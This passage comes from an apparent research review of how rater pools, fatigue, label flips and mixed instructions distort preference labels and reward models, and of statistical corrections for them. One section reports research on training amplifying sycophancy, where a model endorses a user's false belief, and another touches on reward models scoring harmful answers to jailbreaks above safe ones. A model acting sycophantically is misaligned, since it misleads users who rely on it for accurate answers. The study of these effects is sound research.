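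Both results are reassuring about replacing raters with similar ones. They are weaker evidence about raters from a new country or of a new kind, because the teams came from the same vendors. The original raters also preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, a lead too large for a modest change in the pool to reverse.

Screening and training can bring raters closer to the researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with hired raters on 46% of summarization questions, where guessing would give 25%. In the 2020 project, which gave raters feedback and a chat room for questions, researchers and raters agreed on 77% of one set of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Corrected for chance, agreement rose from about 0.28 to 0.54, though the comparisons differed too. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time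 on that set, so a trained rater matched a researcher's choices about as often as another researcher did. However, removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowd workers with screened experts on MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers' label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

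Much of this could be chance, because so few raters judged each pair. If every rater, expert or not, had an 82% chance of choosing the better answer, the two pools would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of the pairs where both crowd workers agree and both experts agree. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs, so the ratings are noisy enough to produce such a result.

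The models' overall win rates are better evidence that the pools differ. Moving from experts to crowd workers changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If the labels were independent and the models appeared equally often, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The ranking of the six models didn't change, but Jha calculates an 86% chance that shifts of this size would move at least one model in a ranking of ten.

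In creative writing, changing the pool of raters can reverse the preference between human and AI text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had graduate training in writing with 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between excerpts written by people and excerpts that AI models wrote from prompts alone. On writing quality, the odds ratio for AI text was 0.13 among the trained writers and 1.82 among the general readers, where 1 means no preference. The general readers barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers), so they had widely varying tastes, chose carelessly, or both.

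Two other comparisons find large gaps between crowd workers and experts, but overstate what those gaps would mean for preference labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives an agreement of −0.35 between the two groups on whether summaries are consistent with their sources, where 0 is chance. The experts gave mostly high scores, while the crowd workers spread theirs more evenly. That difference alone lowers agreement, and it might matter less if both groups were choosing between two summaries. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. With three crowd workers per conversation, each would need only about a 20% chance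 of seeing the reply that way to produce this figure.

### How much do demographics explain?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses to prompts about gender. They report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

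These percentages appear to be changes in odds, so the changes in probability are smaller. Cutting the odds by 18% turns a 50% chance of a higher toxicity rating into 45%, and raising them by 44% turns a 50% chance into 59%. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. When Ali and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings at a time, the models for contrasting groups differed by about 3 to 5 percentage points on the qualities the raters had judged.

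The gap between groups can also depend on the question raters are asked. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters said how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought other people would find them. Demographic groups differed less on the second question.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed demographic differences more strictly. They used four public datasets of people's judgments of hateful, toxic or offensive text, so none of the labels are preferences between AI outputs. They fitted a regression that gave each rater and each text its own baseline, then looked for rater traits, text features and combinations of these that still had a clear effect.

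Including a baseline for each rater makes a big difference. In one dataset, 262 people supplied 13,036 labels, about 50 each. Without baselines, 50 labels from one strict older rater count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict, rather than as one person's habit. An earlier analysis of that dataset found demographic effects. Maurer and colleagues found none, and they suspect this is because they added the baselines.

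In the two datasets analyzed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The number of hateful words in a text also affected older raters' offensiveness scores more than younger raters' scores. A single average for older raters would hide both patterns.

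To see whether such effects hold for new raters, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters in a third dataset into two halves that had judged the same texts. About half of the effects appeared in both halves. They then compared three subsets of the fourth dataset, each with different raters and texts. Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the rater thought the site should remove it. Those questions are so close to asking whether the comment is toxic that they can't help a developer predict how a new pool will answer.

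Some of the effects that did not reappear may still be real. If each half of the raters gave a 70% chance of detecting any real effect, only 54% of the effects detected in at least one half would show up in both. The three subsets were even smaller, each with about 5% of their dataset, and the method is designed to shrink small effects toward zero. Still, the results suggest that a new vendor's raters could give different labels even if they match the old raters on age, gender and politics.

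Individual differences can move the average of a small team even when its demographics stay the same. Suppose people's rates of preferring the shorter of two answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Two teams of 40, hired at random from the same population, would typically differ by about 3 points, and two teams of five by over 9. These differences may have little effect on the finished model. Kirk and colleagues found that people liked a model tuned to their own past feedback only slightly more than one trained on everyone's pooled feedback. But the tuning used only about 46 ratings per person, so more data might have widened the gap.

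### Raters who paste in an AI's answers

A pool can also change without anyone joining or leaving, if its members start using chatbots to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from AI. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used AI to write text, and that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, admitted using it for open-ended questions.

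The share of raters who use AI to answer seems to depend heavily on where they are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two sites in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. But the gap between the sites is far too large to be chance, and a developer who moved a writing task from one to the other could end up with a very different pool.

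Suspected AI users also answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from everyone else. This doesn't show that a chatbot chose their answers, because the comparison is largely between two sites. By the paper's percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk. Suspected users also did worse than everyone else on a reading question (67% correct, against 91%) that three leading chatbots all answered correctly. Many of them probably used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

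Raters who submit a chatbot's choices as their own would shift preference labels in the same way as any other change in the mix of raters. If 20% of raters use a chatbot that picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and the other raters are evenly split, longer answers win 56% of the labels. Checks based on agreement would tend to keep these raters, as they keep any raters who share a bias.

Raters who use AI would also be hard to catch. Nearly two thirds of the researchers who had noticed AI use told Velutharambath and colleagues that unusually fast work was a sign of it, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were, if anything, slower than the others. Tracking what people paste can expose a rater who submits an AI-written justification, but not one who photographs two answers, asks a chatbot which is better and clicks its choice. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk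 reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

Raters can move toward an AI's view even when they make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions influenced crowd workers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. It is an open question whether experts would be less influenced.

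### Is a pool difference an error?

Replacing general readers with trained writers makes the labels worse if the developer wants stories that the public enjoys, but better if the developer wants writing that writers admire. Two pools may also differ only in how they understand a word such as "helpful", the problem that Ghafouri and colleagues raised.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what happens when the pool of raters changes depends on the role raters are supposed to play. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about something the designers don't know, or have the authority to decide as members of a population.

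Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a famous rap verse. Answer A quotes the verse in full, including a slur, while answer B replaces the slur with asterisks. As before, 60% of group X and 40% of group Y prefer A, and the vendor's new mix of raters has raised A's share of the labels from 50% to 56%.

If the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, the right label is the one the designers would choose. The new pool is better than the old one if the designers would quote the verse in full, although 44% of its labels are still mistakes, and worse if they would use asterisks. The size of each group in the wider population doesn't matter. The developer should hire people who reproduce the designers' choices, test them against the designers' own answers and treat the remaining disagreement as noise.

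If the raters are giving evidence about what a community finds offensive, the makeup of that community matters. In a community that is half X and half Y, the old figure of 50% was right and the new one is off by six points. The developer should recruit a representative pool or reweight the labels to match the community, and should record the split instead of only the winner. Coyne would classify this case the same way, since offensiveness depends on what people in the community believe. But whether answer A quotes the verse accurately is a question of fact, so the developer needs raters who know the song, and a pool that represents the public has no special advantage.

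If the raters have authority, they act as a kind of "mini-legislature". Their authority comes from being a random or representative sample, and the company has to agree in advance to accept their decision. A pool that is 80% X has no such authority in a population that is half Y. Changing the mix is then more like changing who may vote than like making a measurement error. Under majority rule, which Coyne treats as a starting point but not as the only fair method, the change turns a tie into a victory for A.

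Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because its designers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On that view, it isn't a flaw that the raters were unlike the public. But the designers also tested how well candidates could recognize speech that is sensitive for different groups, which fits the evidence role better. And they told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear by whose standard. Different raters may interpret that instruction differently, so a new pool could change the mix of interpretations as well as preferences.

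Coyne recommends dividing the work by the quality being judged: the company's own judgment for tone, knowledgeable raters for medication doses, and a representative panel for whether a chatbot should take a stand on a political controversy. An ordinary preference label doesn't allow this, because a rater who chooses answer A may be responding to its tone, accuracy and politics at once. Separate labels would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne leaves that decision open but notes that the same three roles apply to whoever makes it.

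## What does a reward model learn from distorted labels?

Tired raters, a new screen layout and a new vendor can affect a reward model only through the labels. When many raters have judged the same pair, the Bradley-Terry model converts the share who preferred answer A, *p*, into a margin:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A share of 50% gives a margin of 0, and a share of 80% gives 1.39. If the reward model fits every share exactly, how a distortion changes *p* determines how it changes the reward. Real reward models only approximate this, because they learn from a few labels per pair and apply the same patterns to every pair.

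### Leniency toward every answer

If a lenient rater adds *c* to the value of both answers, the *c* cancels out of the margin, (*r*<sub>A</sub> + *c*) − (*r*<sub>B</sub> + *c*) = *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>, so the preference labels don't change.

When raters score answers one at a time, differences in leniency can look like differences in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a lenient rater gives one 5 out of 7 and a strict rater gives the other 3. A developer who compares the two scores will record the first answer as clearly better. If the lenient raters judged mostly short answers, the reward model would learn to favor short answers.

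Leniency may explain a pattern in the models that Ali and colleagues trained on ratings from different groups. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, and men gave lower ratings for toxicity than women did. Yet when GPT-4o-mini scored the models, those trained on conservatives' ratings were about 5 points less emotionally aware than those trained on liberals' ratings, and those trained on men's ratings were 3.5 points more toxic than those trained on women's. This could happen if lenient ratings change a model less during training. But the groups may also have liked different responses, which would change the models even if neither group was more lenient overall.

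### Random flips

Now suppose that each label has a chance ε of coming out reversed, whichever answer the rater really preferred. The recorded share is then:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With an assumed flip rate of 10%, a true share of 80% appears as 74%, and the margin falls from 1.39 to 1.05. Clear preferences shrink by a larger proportion than close ones:

| True share | True margin | Share with 10% flips | Margin with 10% flips |
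|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 88% | 2.03 |

Flipped labels do not change which answer comes out ahead unless at least half of the labels are flipped, but they do make slight preferences harder to detect. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are flipped as when none are, and over six times as many when 30% are.

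Wu flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs from the public Anthropic dataset and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion. On 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, the average margin fell by half at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred, fell little at first. The smaller model lost 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, where the labels no longer contain information, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than guessing.

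Wu warns that developers would miss the damage because they usually check accuracy, which stays steady. This steadiness follows from the formula, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. With unlimited labels, accuracy wouldn't fall until the flip rate reached 50%.

The halving points fit the formula less well. If a model reproduced every share exactly, its average margin would halve at a flip rate of 25% or lower, but the larger model's estimated halving point is 32.6%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise. However, the two models also differ in design and training settings, and the experiment tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% depends on the curve Wu fitted to the results.

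A developer can partly offset smaller margins by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so they are not harmful in themselves. Changes in the ranking are more serious. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of about 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% flipped, it reversed about 20%. Most of these reversals don't show up in accuracy, because some correct earlier mistakes and so offset new ones. Some would happen without any flips, since two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points rarely rank every pair the same way.

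Flipping labels also strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random label errors can therefore bias a reward model toward longer answers, perhaps because length is still easy to learn when the evidence about quality is weak.

To measure the effect on the answers a user would receive, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that model also made the selection, the average score was 0.335 higher than for a random choice. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was close to zero at 50%. The test measures how far the other models departed from the one trained on the original labels, and people might not have noticed the difference.

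Wu also warns that every corrupted model gave its selected answer a higher score as the number of candidates grew, which creates an illusion of progress. But the scores would rise even if they were drawn at random, because the highest of 64 is usually larger than the highest of two.

In a further test, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while flipping the clearest pairs left most of it intact. This matters because raters probably mislabel close pairs most often. But the finding is surprising and needs replication, because under the Bradley-Terry penalty, flipped clear pairs should push the model much harder in the wrong direction. Flipping a pair with a margin of 3 raises its penalty from 0.05 to 3.05, but flipping a pair with a margin of 0.1 raises it only from 0.64 to 0.74.

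*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how random label flips affect a finished language model trained with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. A model trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons against a model trained on clean labels, and one trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. An equally good model would have won 50%.

The flips in both experiments were artificial, and real errors are probably less evenly spread. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) notes that longer answers demand more of a rater and may lead to more mistakes. Suppose raters flip 5% of labels on pairs of short answers and 30% on pairs of long ones. An 80% preference would then appear as 77% for the short answers and 62% for the long ones, and the reward model would learn margins of 1.21 and 0.49. The same difference in quality would produce less than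 half the margin when the answers are long, even though no rater favored long or short answers.

### A leaning toward one feature

Suppose that working conditions raise the share of raters who choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers from 50% to 53%. The reward model's margin between the two answers then rises from 0 to 0.12. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use these numbers to illustrate their hypothesis about distressed raters. They get the 3-point increase by assuming, without measurements, that affected raters supply a fifth of the labels and choose the warmer answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would.

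A reward model usually receives only the text of the prompt and the answer, which shows how warm the answer is but not which raters were distressed. The simplest way to fit the shifted labels is therefore to add about 0.12 to the score of every warm answer. If raters instead favored the answer on the left, and the sides were random, nothing in the text would correlate with that bias.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately trained a reward model to prefer lists. They removed every pair containing a list from a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled. Then they added pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list, and always marked the list version as better. The added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs. The reward model preferred the list version in 77.5% of 200 test pairs, compared with 51% without the added pairs. When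 the added pairs made up only 0.14% of the data, the figure was still 71.5%.

A slight bias among raters would not necessarily have such a large effect. The added pairs were a tiny share of the data but supplied all of the evidence about lists. When two answers differ only in format, even an extra reward of 0.01 for lists makes the list score higher. The 77.5% therefore measures how consistently the model favored lists, not how strongly.

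In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for biases already in the labels. They sampled 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many public reward models. The collection combines several datasets, not all of them labeled by people. When only one answer in a pair used a structured format such as a list, the label favored that answer 65.5% of the time. They then made pairs that differed mainly in structure, and the models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

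A reward model that learned the 65.5% preference for structure exactly would give structure a margin of 0.64, so it would prefer the structured version every time the answers were otherwise equal. The jump from 65.5% to 89.5% therefore need not be exaggeration. People who judged the same pairs also mostly agreed with the reward models about structure.

Reward models and people agreed much less about jargon. In training pairs where only one answer had jargon, that answer won only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models went against the human majority on more than half of the test pairs for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested length, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, answers with more of the feature tended to get higher scores from reward models (an average correlation of 0.36), but people were slightly less likely to choose them (−0.12).

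A reward model can learn to reward a feature that raters don't value, even when the raters are unbiased. If expert answers tend to contain jargon and raters favor the expertise, the model may learn to reward the jargon. Rewarding a feature therefore does not by itself show that rating conditions distorted the labels.

### How training enlarges a leaning

Training a language model against the reward model can turn a small leaning into a large change in behavior. In the ideal solution, adding 0.12 to the margin multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the plain one by $e^{0.12/\tau}$, where τ is again the penalty weight. Suppose the language model would otherwise write the warm answer half of the time:

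| Penalty weight τ | Odds multiplied by | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

The language model matches the 53% in the labels when τ is 1, but when τ is 0.1, a 3-point shift among the raters becomes a 27-point shift in the model's answers.

A weight of 0.1 is realistic. Zhang and colleagues used it for direct preference optimization, and 0.01 for reinforcement learning. But the formula assumes that training reaches the best possible balance between score and penalty, and real training usually stops well before that. At 0.01 the formula gives a factor of about 160,000, which isn't a sensible forecast.

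Zhang and colleagues observed amplification in practice. Their language model already used a lot of lists and bold type, and direct preference optimization made it use more. This happened even with the reward model trained without the added pairs, and that model had no clear preference for lists and only a mild one for bold type.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition for this kind of amplification. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. For a given prompt, let *q* be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief. Training changes that share by:

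$$q(1-q)\,\frac{M_{\text{agree}} - M_{\text{correct}}}{M_{\text{all}}}$$

Each *M* is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over a different set of the starting model's answers: those that agree with the user, those that correct the user, and all of them. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when the model agrees half of the time and zero when it always agrees or always corrects. A biased reward therefore has little effect on questions where the starting model almost never agrees with the user's mistake.

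Training with a heavy penalty increases sycophancy if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. With a light penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if the correcting answers have the higher average.

Shapira and colleagues traced the difference in average scores back to the labels. The difference depends on the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, averaged over the comparisons. This average can favor one kind of answer even when most labels favor the other. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine mediocre corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one. It wins 54% of all these comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, so the corrections get the higher average score.

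The researchers then collected prompts in which a user makes a mistake. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This nearly follows from the averages, because the highest-scoring answer usually comes from the group with the higher average. The experiment doesn't show that biased raters caused these scores, because a reward model that can't tell which answer is right could produce the same ones.

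Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is greater when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, as in PRISM, because that person holds the mistaken belief in the prompt. Developers control who labels the answers, so they could test this by randomly assigning each prompt's answers to its author or to another rater.

### Raters who err together

Correlation between raters doesn't change the expected shift from 50% to 53%, but it makes the shift harder to detect. Suppose *N* raters supply one label each and work in equal groups of *n*, and that any two labels from the same group have a correlation of ρ. Their labels carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

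$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent labels. The researchers assumed this correlation, and they say nobody has measured it among preference raters. At a correlation of 0.01, the labels would carry as much information as about 334 independent ones.

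Hiring more people into the same five groups would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, five groups of any size provide no more information than 50 independent labels. A hundred groups of ten would provide as much information as 526 independent labels would.

With 1,000 independent labels, a share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With the equivalent of 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, so a 3-point shift could easily be mistaken for chance, but the reward model would still learn from it. Group leanings that might cancel out across hundreds of vendors and offices may not do so across five, and the labels alone don't show whether a leaning is specific to those five groups or common among raters in general.

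### One score for mixed conditions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the standard the rater applied. The paper proves that fitting one score per output to labels from mixed hidden contexts ranks the outputs by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an output wins against the others. The proof assumes that labels are unlimited and that every pair is compared equally often.

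In the best Bradley-Terry fit, the number of wins the scores predict for each output equals its actual number of wins, so an output with more wins must have a higher score.

This can put the wrong answer on top. Suppose that unhurried raters supply 55% of the labels and rank a thorough answer first, a brief answer second and a brief answer with a typo third. Hurried raters supply the other 45%, and they rank both brief answers above the thorough one. The win rates are:

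| Answer | Against thorough | Against brief | Against brief with typo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Brief | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Brief with typo | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The thorough answer beats the brief one in direct comparisons, but the brief answer gets the higher score because it has the higher average. Its fitted lead of about 0.53 implies that 63% of raters prefer it to the thorough answer, when only 45% do. Without the answer with the typo, the thorough answer would have scored highest.

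Mixed conditions don't always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking matches the outputs' average value if the hidden context acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every output. Raters' ordinary slips may roughly fit this assumption, but a preference for brevity that appears only under time pressure does not.

In another of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and would slightly rather read something else, the information loses most comparisons, even though it matters a great deal to the other 20%. Comparisons don't record how much each user cares. The researchers proved that, for this reason, no method can always recover an answer's average value to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited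 labels.

They also tested the effect of mixed instructions on real labels. Raters judged about half of the Anthropic dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both halves does not receive that information. The researchers gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Labels used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
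|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks, far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. A developer looking only at the last column could miss this and conclude that mixing the labels did little damage. The two halves of the dataset also contain different conversations, so the instructions are not the only difference between the models.

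### Rewards learned from randomly assigned conditions

Random assignment would separate the effect of the rating conditions from that of the conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it in their driving game. To compare the groups, they divided each group's labels into training sets in many different ways and counted how often the resulting vehicle drove almost perfectly.

Changing only the question, to ask about either immediate outcomes or good decisions, made near-perfect driving more common than with the ordinary wording. This happened even though asking about good decisions had not significantly changed the labels. In the version with tunnels, asking about good decisions helped only with larger training sets. The groups were small, and the researchers compared the results by looking at graphs instead of using a statistical test, so a few unusually careful raters could account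 for the differences.

Kern and colleagues also trained five models on labels collected under randomly assigned conditions, but those models classify tweets. In a similar experiment with chatbot answers, researchers could randomly assign raters to a rushed or an unhurried session, have both groups judge the same pairs, and train several reward models on each group's labels. They could then compare how the models score new answers that differ only in length or warmth. Comparing accuracy alone could miss the effect, as it nearly did in Wu's experiment.

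## Can the distortion be corrected after the labels are collected?

Statistical corrections can remove some of the distortion after the labels are collected, but each relies on an assumption about how the raters made errors. By then, the developer can no longer randomize the rating conditions.

### Dropping raters or weighting their votes

The simplest correction is to drop raters who contradict themselves or often disagree with everyone else. This reduces random label noise if their labels are mostly errors and their views otherwise resemble those of the raters who stay. But in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, the inconsistent raters were also more lenient, and removing them changed many verdicts. Dropping raters also can't remove a leaning that the remaining raters share.

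A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 keeps everyone and estimates how far to trust each rater, without an answer key. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge the same 100 pairs, and all three agree on 44 of them. On the rest, the other two outvote Ana 12 times, Ben 14 times and Cleo 30 times. A simple version of the method has four steps:

1. Treat the majority choice as correct for now. Ana matches it on 88% of pairs, Ben on 86% and Cleo on 70%.
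2. Use these rates to weigh each vote. When Ana disagrees with the other two, the weight for her choice is 88/12 = 7.3, and the weight for theirs is (86/14) × (70/30) = 14.3. Her choice therefore has a 34% chance of being right.
3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy using these chances. Each pair on which Ana stood alone now counts as 0.34 of a correct answer for her and 0.66 for the others. The rates become 86%, 84% and 63%.
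4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing, at 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

With the final rates, Ana's vote has a weight of 9, and the other two votes have a combined weight of 4 × 1.5 = 6. Her choice now has a 60% chance of being right, so the method selects it over the majority's choice on those 12 pairs. Cleo's vote gets little weight because she agrees with each of the others less than 60% of the time, while they agree with each other on 74% of pairs.

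The full method estimates separate error rates for pairs where the first answer is better and pairs where the second is, so it can also detect a rater's bias toward the first or second position. It assumes that one answer is better for everybody and that raters make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cleo both favored long answers, they would agree more often, and the method would give their labels more weight and Ana's less.

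Hard pairs also break the independence assumption, because they mislead several raters at once. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how hard each item is. GLAD, an older extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), multiplies a rater's ability by the item's easiness to get the log-odds of a correct label. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1.

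In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They also gave less weight in training to pairs on which the reliable raters disagreed. Across two language models, three training methods and three benchmark scores, the correction improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly. In one typical case, a model's win rate against an older GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. AI judges scored these benchmarks, so the gains may not match what people would notice.

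It is also unclear how much the gains depended on knowing which rater gave each label. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's place in the list as a substitute, and most scores still improved. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties and left them out of training, compared with 12% under simple voting. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on clearer pairs. In the case above, just dropping the labels that raters were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2%, about half the full gain.

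### Loss functions for flipped labels

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per pair, and many datasets have only one. Noise-robust loss functions instead change the penalty that a model receives for each label during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one for direct preference optimization, which assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped:

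$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen, rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected, chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The first *L* is the usual penalty, and the second is the penalty if the label were reversed. Subtracting the second cancels the average effect of the flips. For a pair with many labels, the correction turns a recorded share *p′* into (*p′* − ε)/(1 − 2ε), the inverse of the earlier flip formula. With 10% flips, a recorded 74% becomes the true 80%. A developer who wrongly assumes 20% flips will get 90%. With 50% flips, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

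The correction doesn't remove directional bias and can slightly enlarge it, because the formula increases every departure from 50%, whatever caused it. If distressed raters have moved a tied pair from 50% to 53%, correcting for a 10% rate of flipped labels gives 54%.

Other loss functions need less information. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes that a method called ROPO works without a known flip rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists methods that soften every label, reduce the influence of uncertain pairs, or treat corrupted labels as rare outliers.

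Robust losses can do harm when the labels are clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares ordinary training with two robust methods on a task where language models design reward functions. Without added noise, ordinary training had a win rate of 55.0%, against 40.0% and 35.3% for the robust methods. With a low level of simulated noise, ordinary training fell to 45.0%, and the robust methods reached 54.8% and 63.9%. A developer would therefore need to know roughly how noisy the labels are before choosing a method. Because the noise was simulated, these results are not evidence about how the methods handle labels from tired or biased raters.

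### Adding terms for the rater, the side and the time

Exam boards have long had to deal with harsh and lenient graders. A standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives every grader a severity term. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it for AI outputs as:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

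Here θ is the quality of output *n*, δ is how hard it is to score well on question *i*, ρ is the severity of rater *j*, and τ is how reluctant that rater is to go from one score to the next. If θ is 1 and the other terms are zero, a rater with a severity of −0.5 gives the higher of two neighboring scores 82% of the time, and one with a severity of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. The model can separate quality from severity only if raters are linked by scoring some of the same outputs, directly or through a chain of other raters.

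Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to scores that 15 raters gave in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback overtook both the human-written summaries and T5, the AI system with the best raw average. This is surprising, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's average about equally. After a joint version of the model failed, the researchers fitted it to each system separately. Separate fits may not share a zero point, which alone could change the ranking. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

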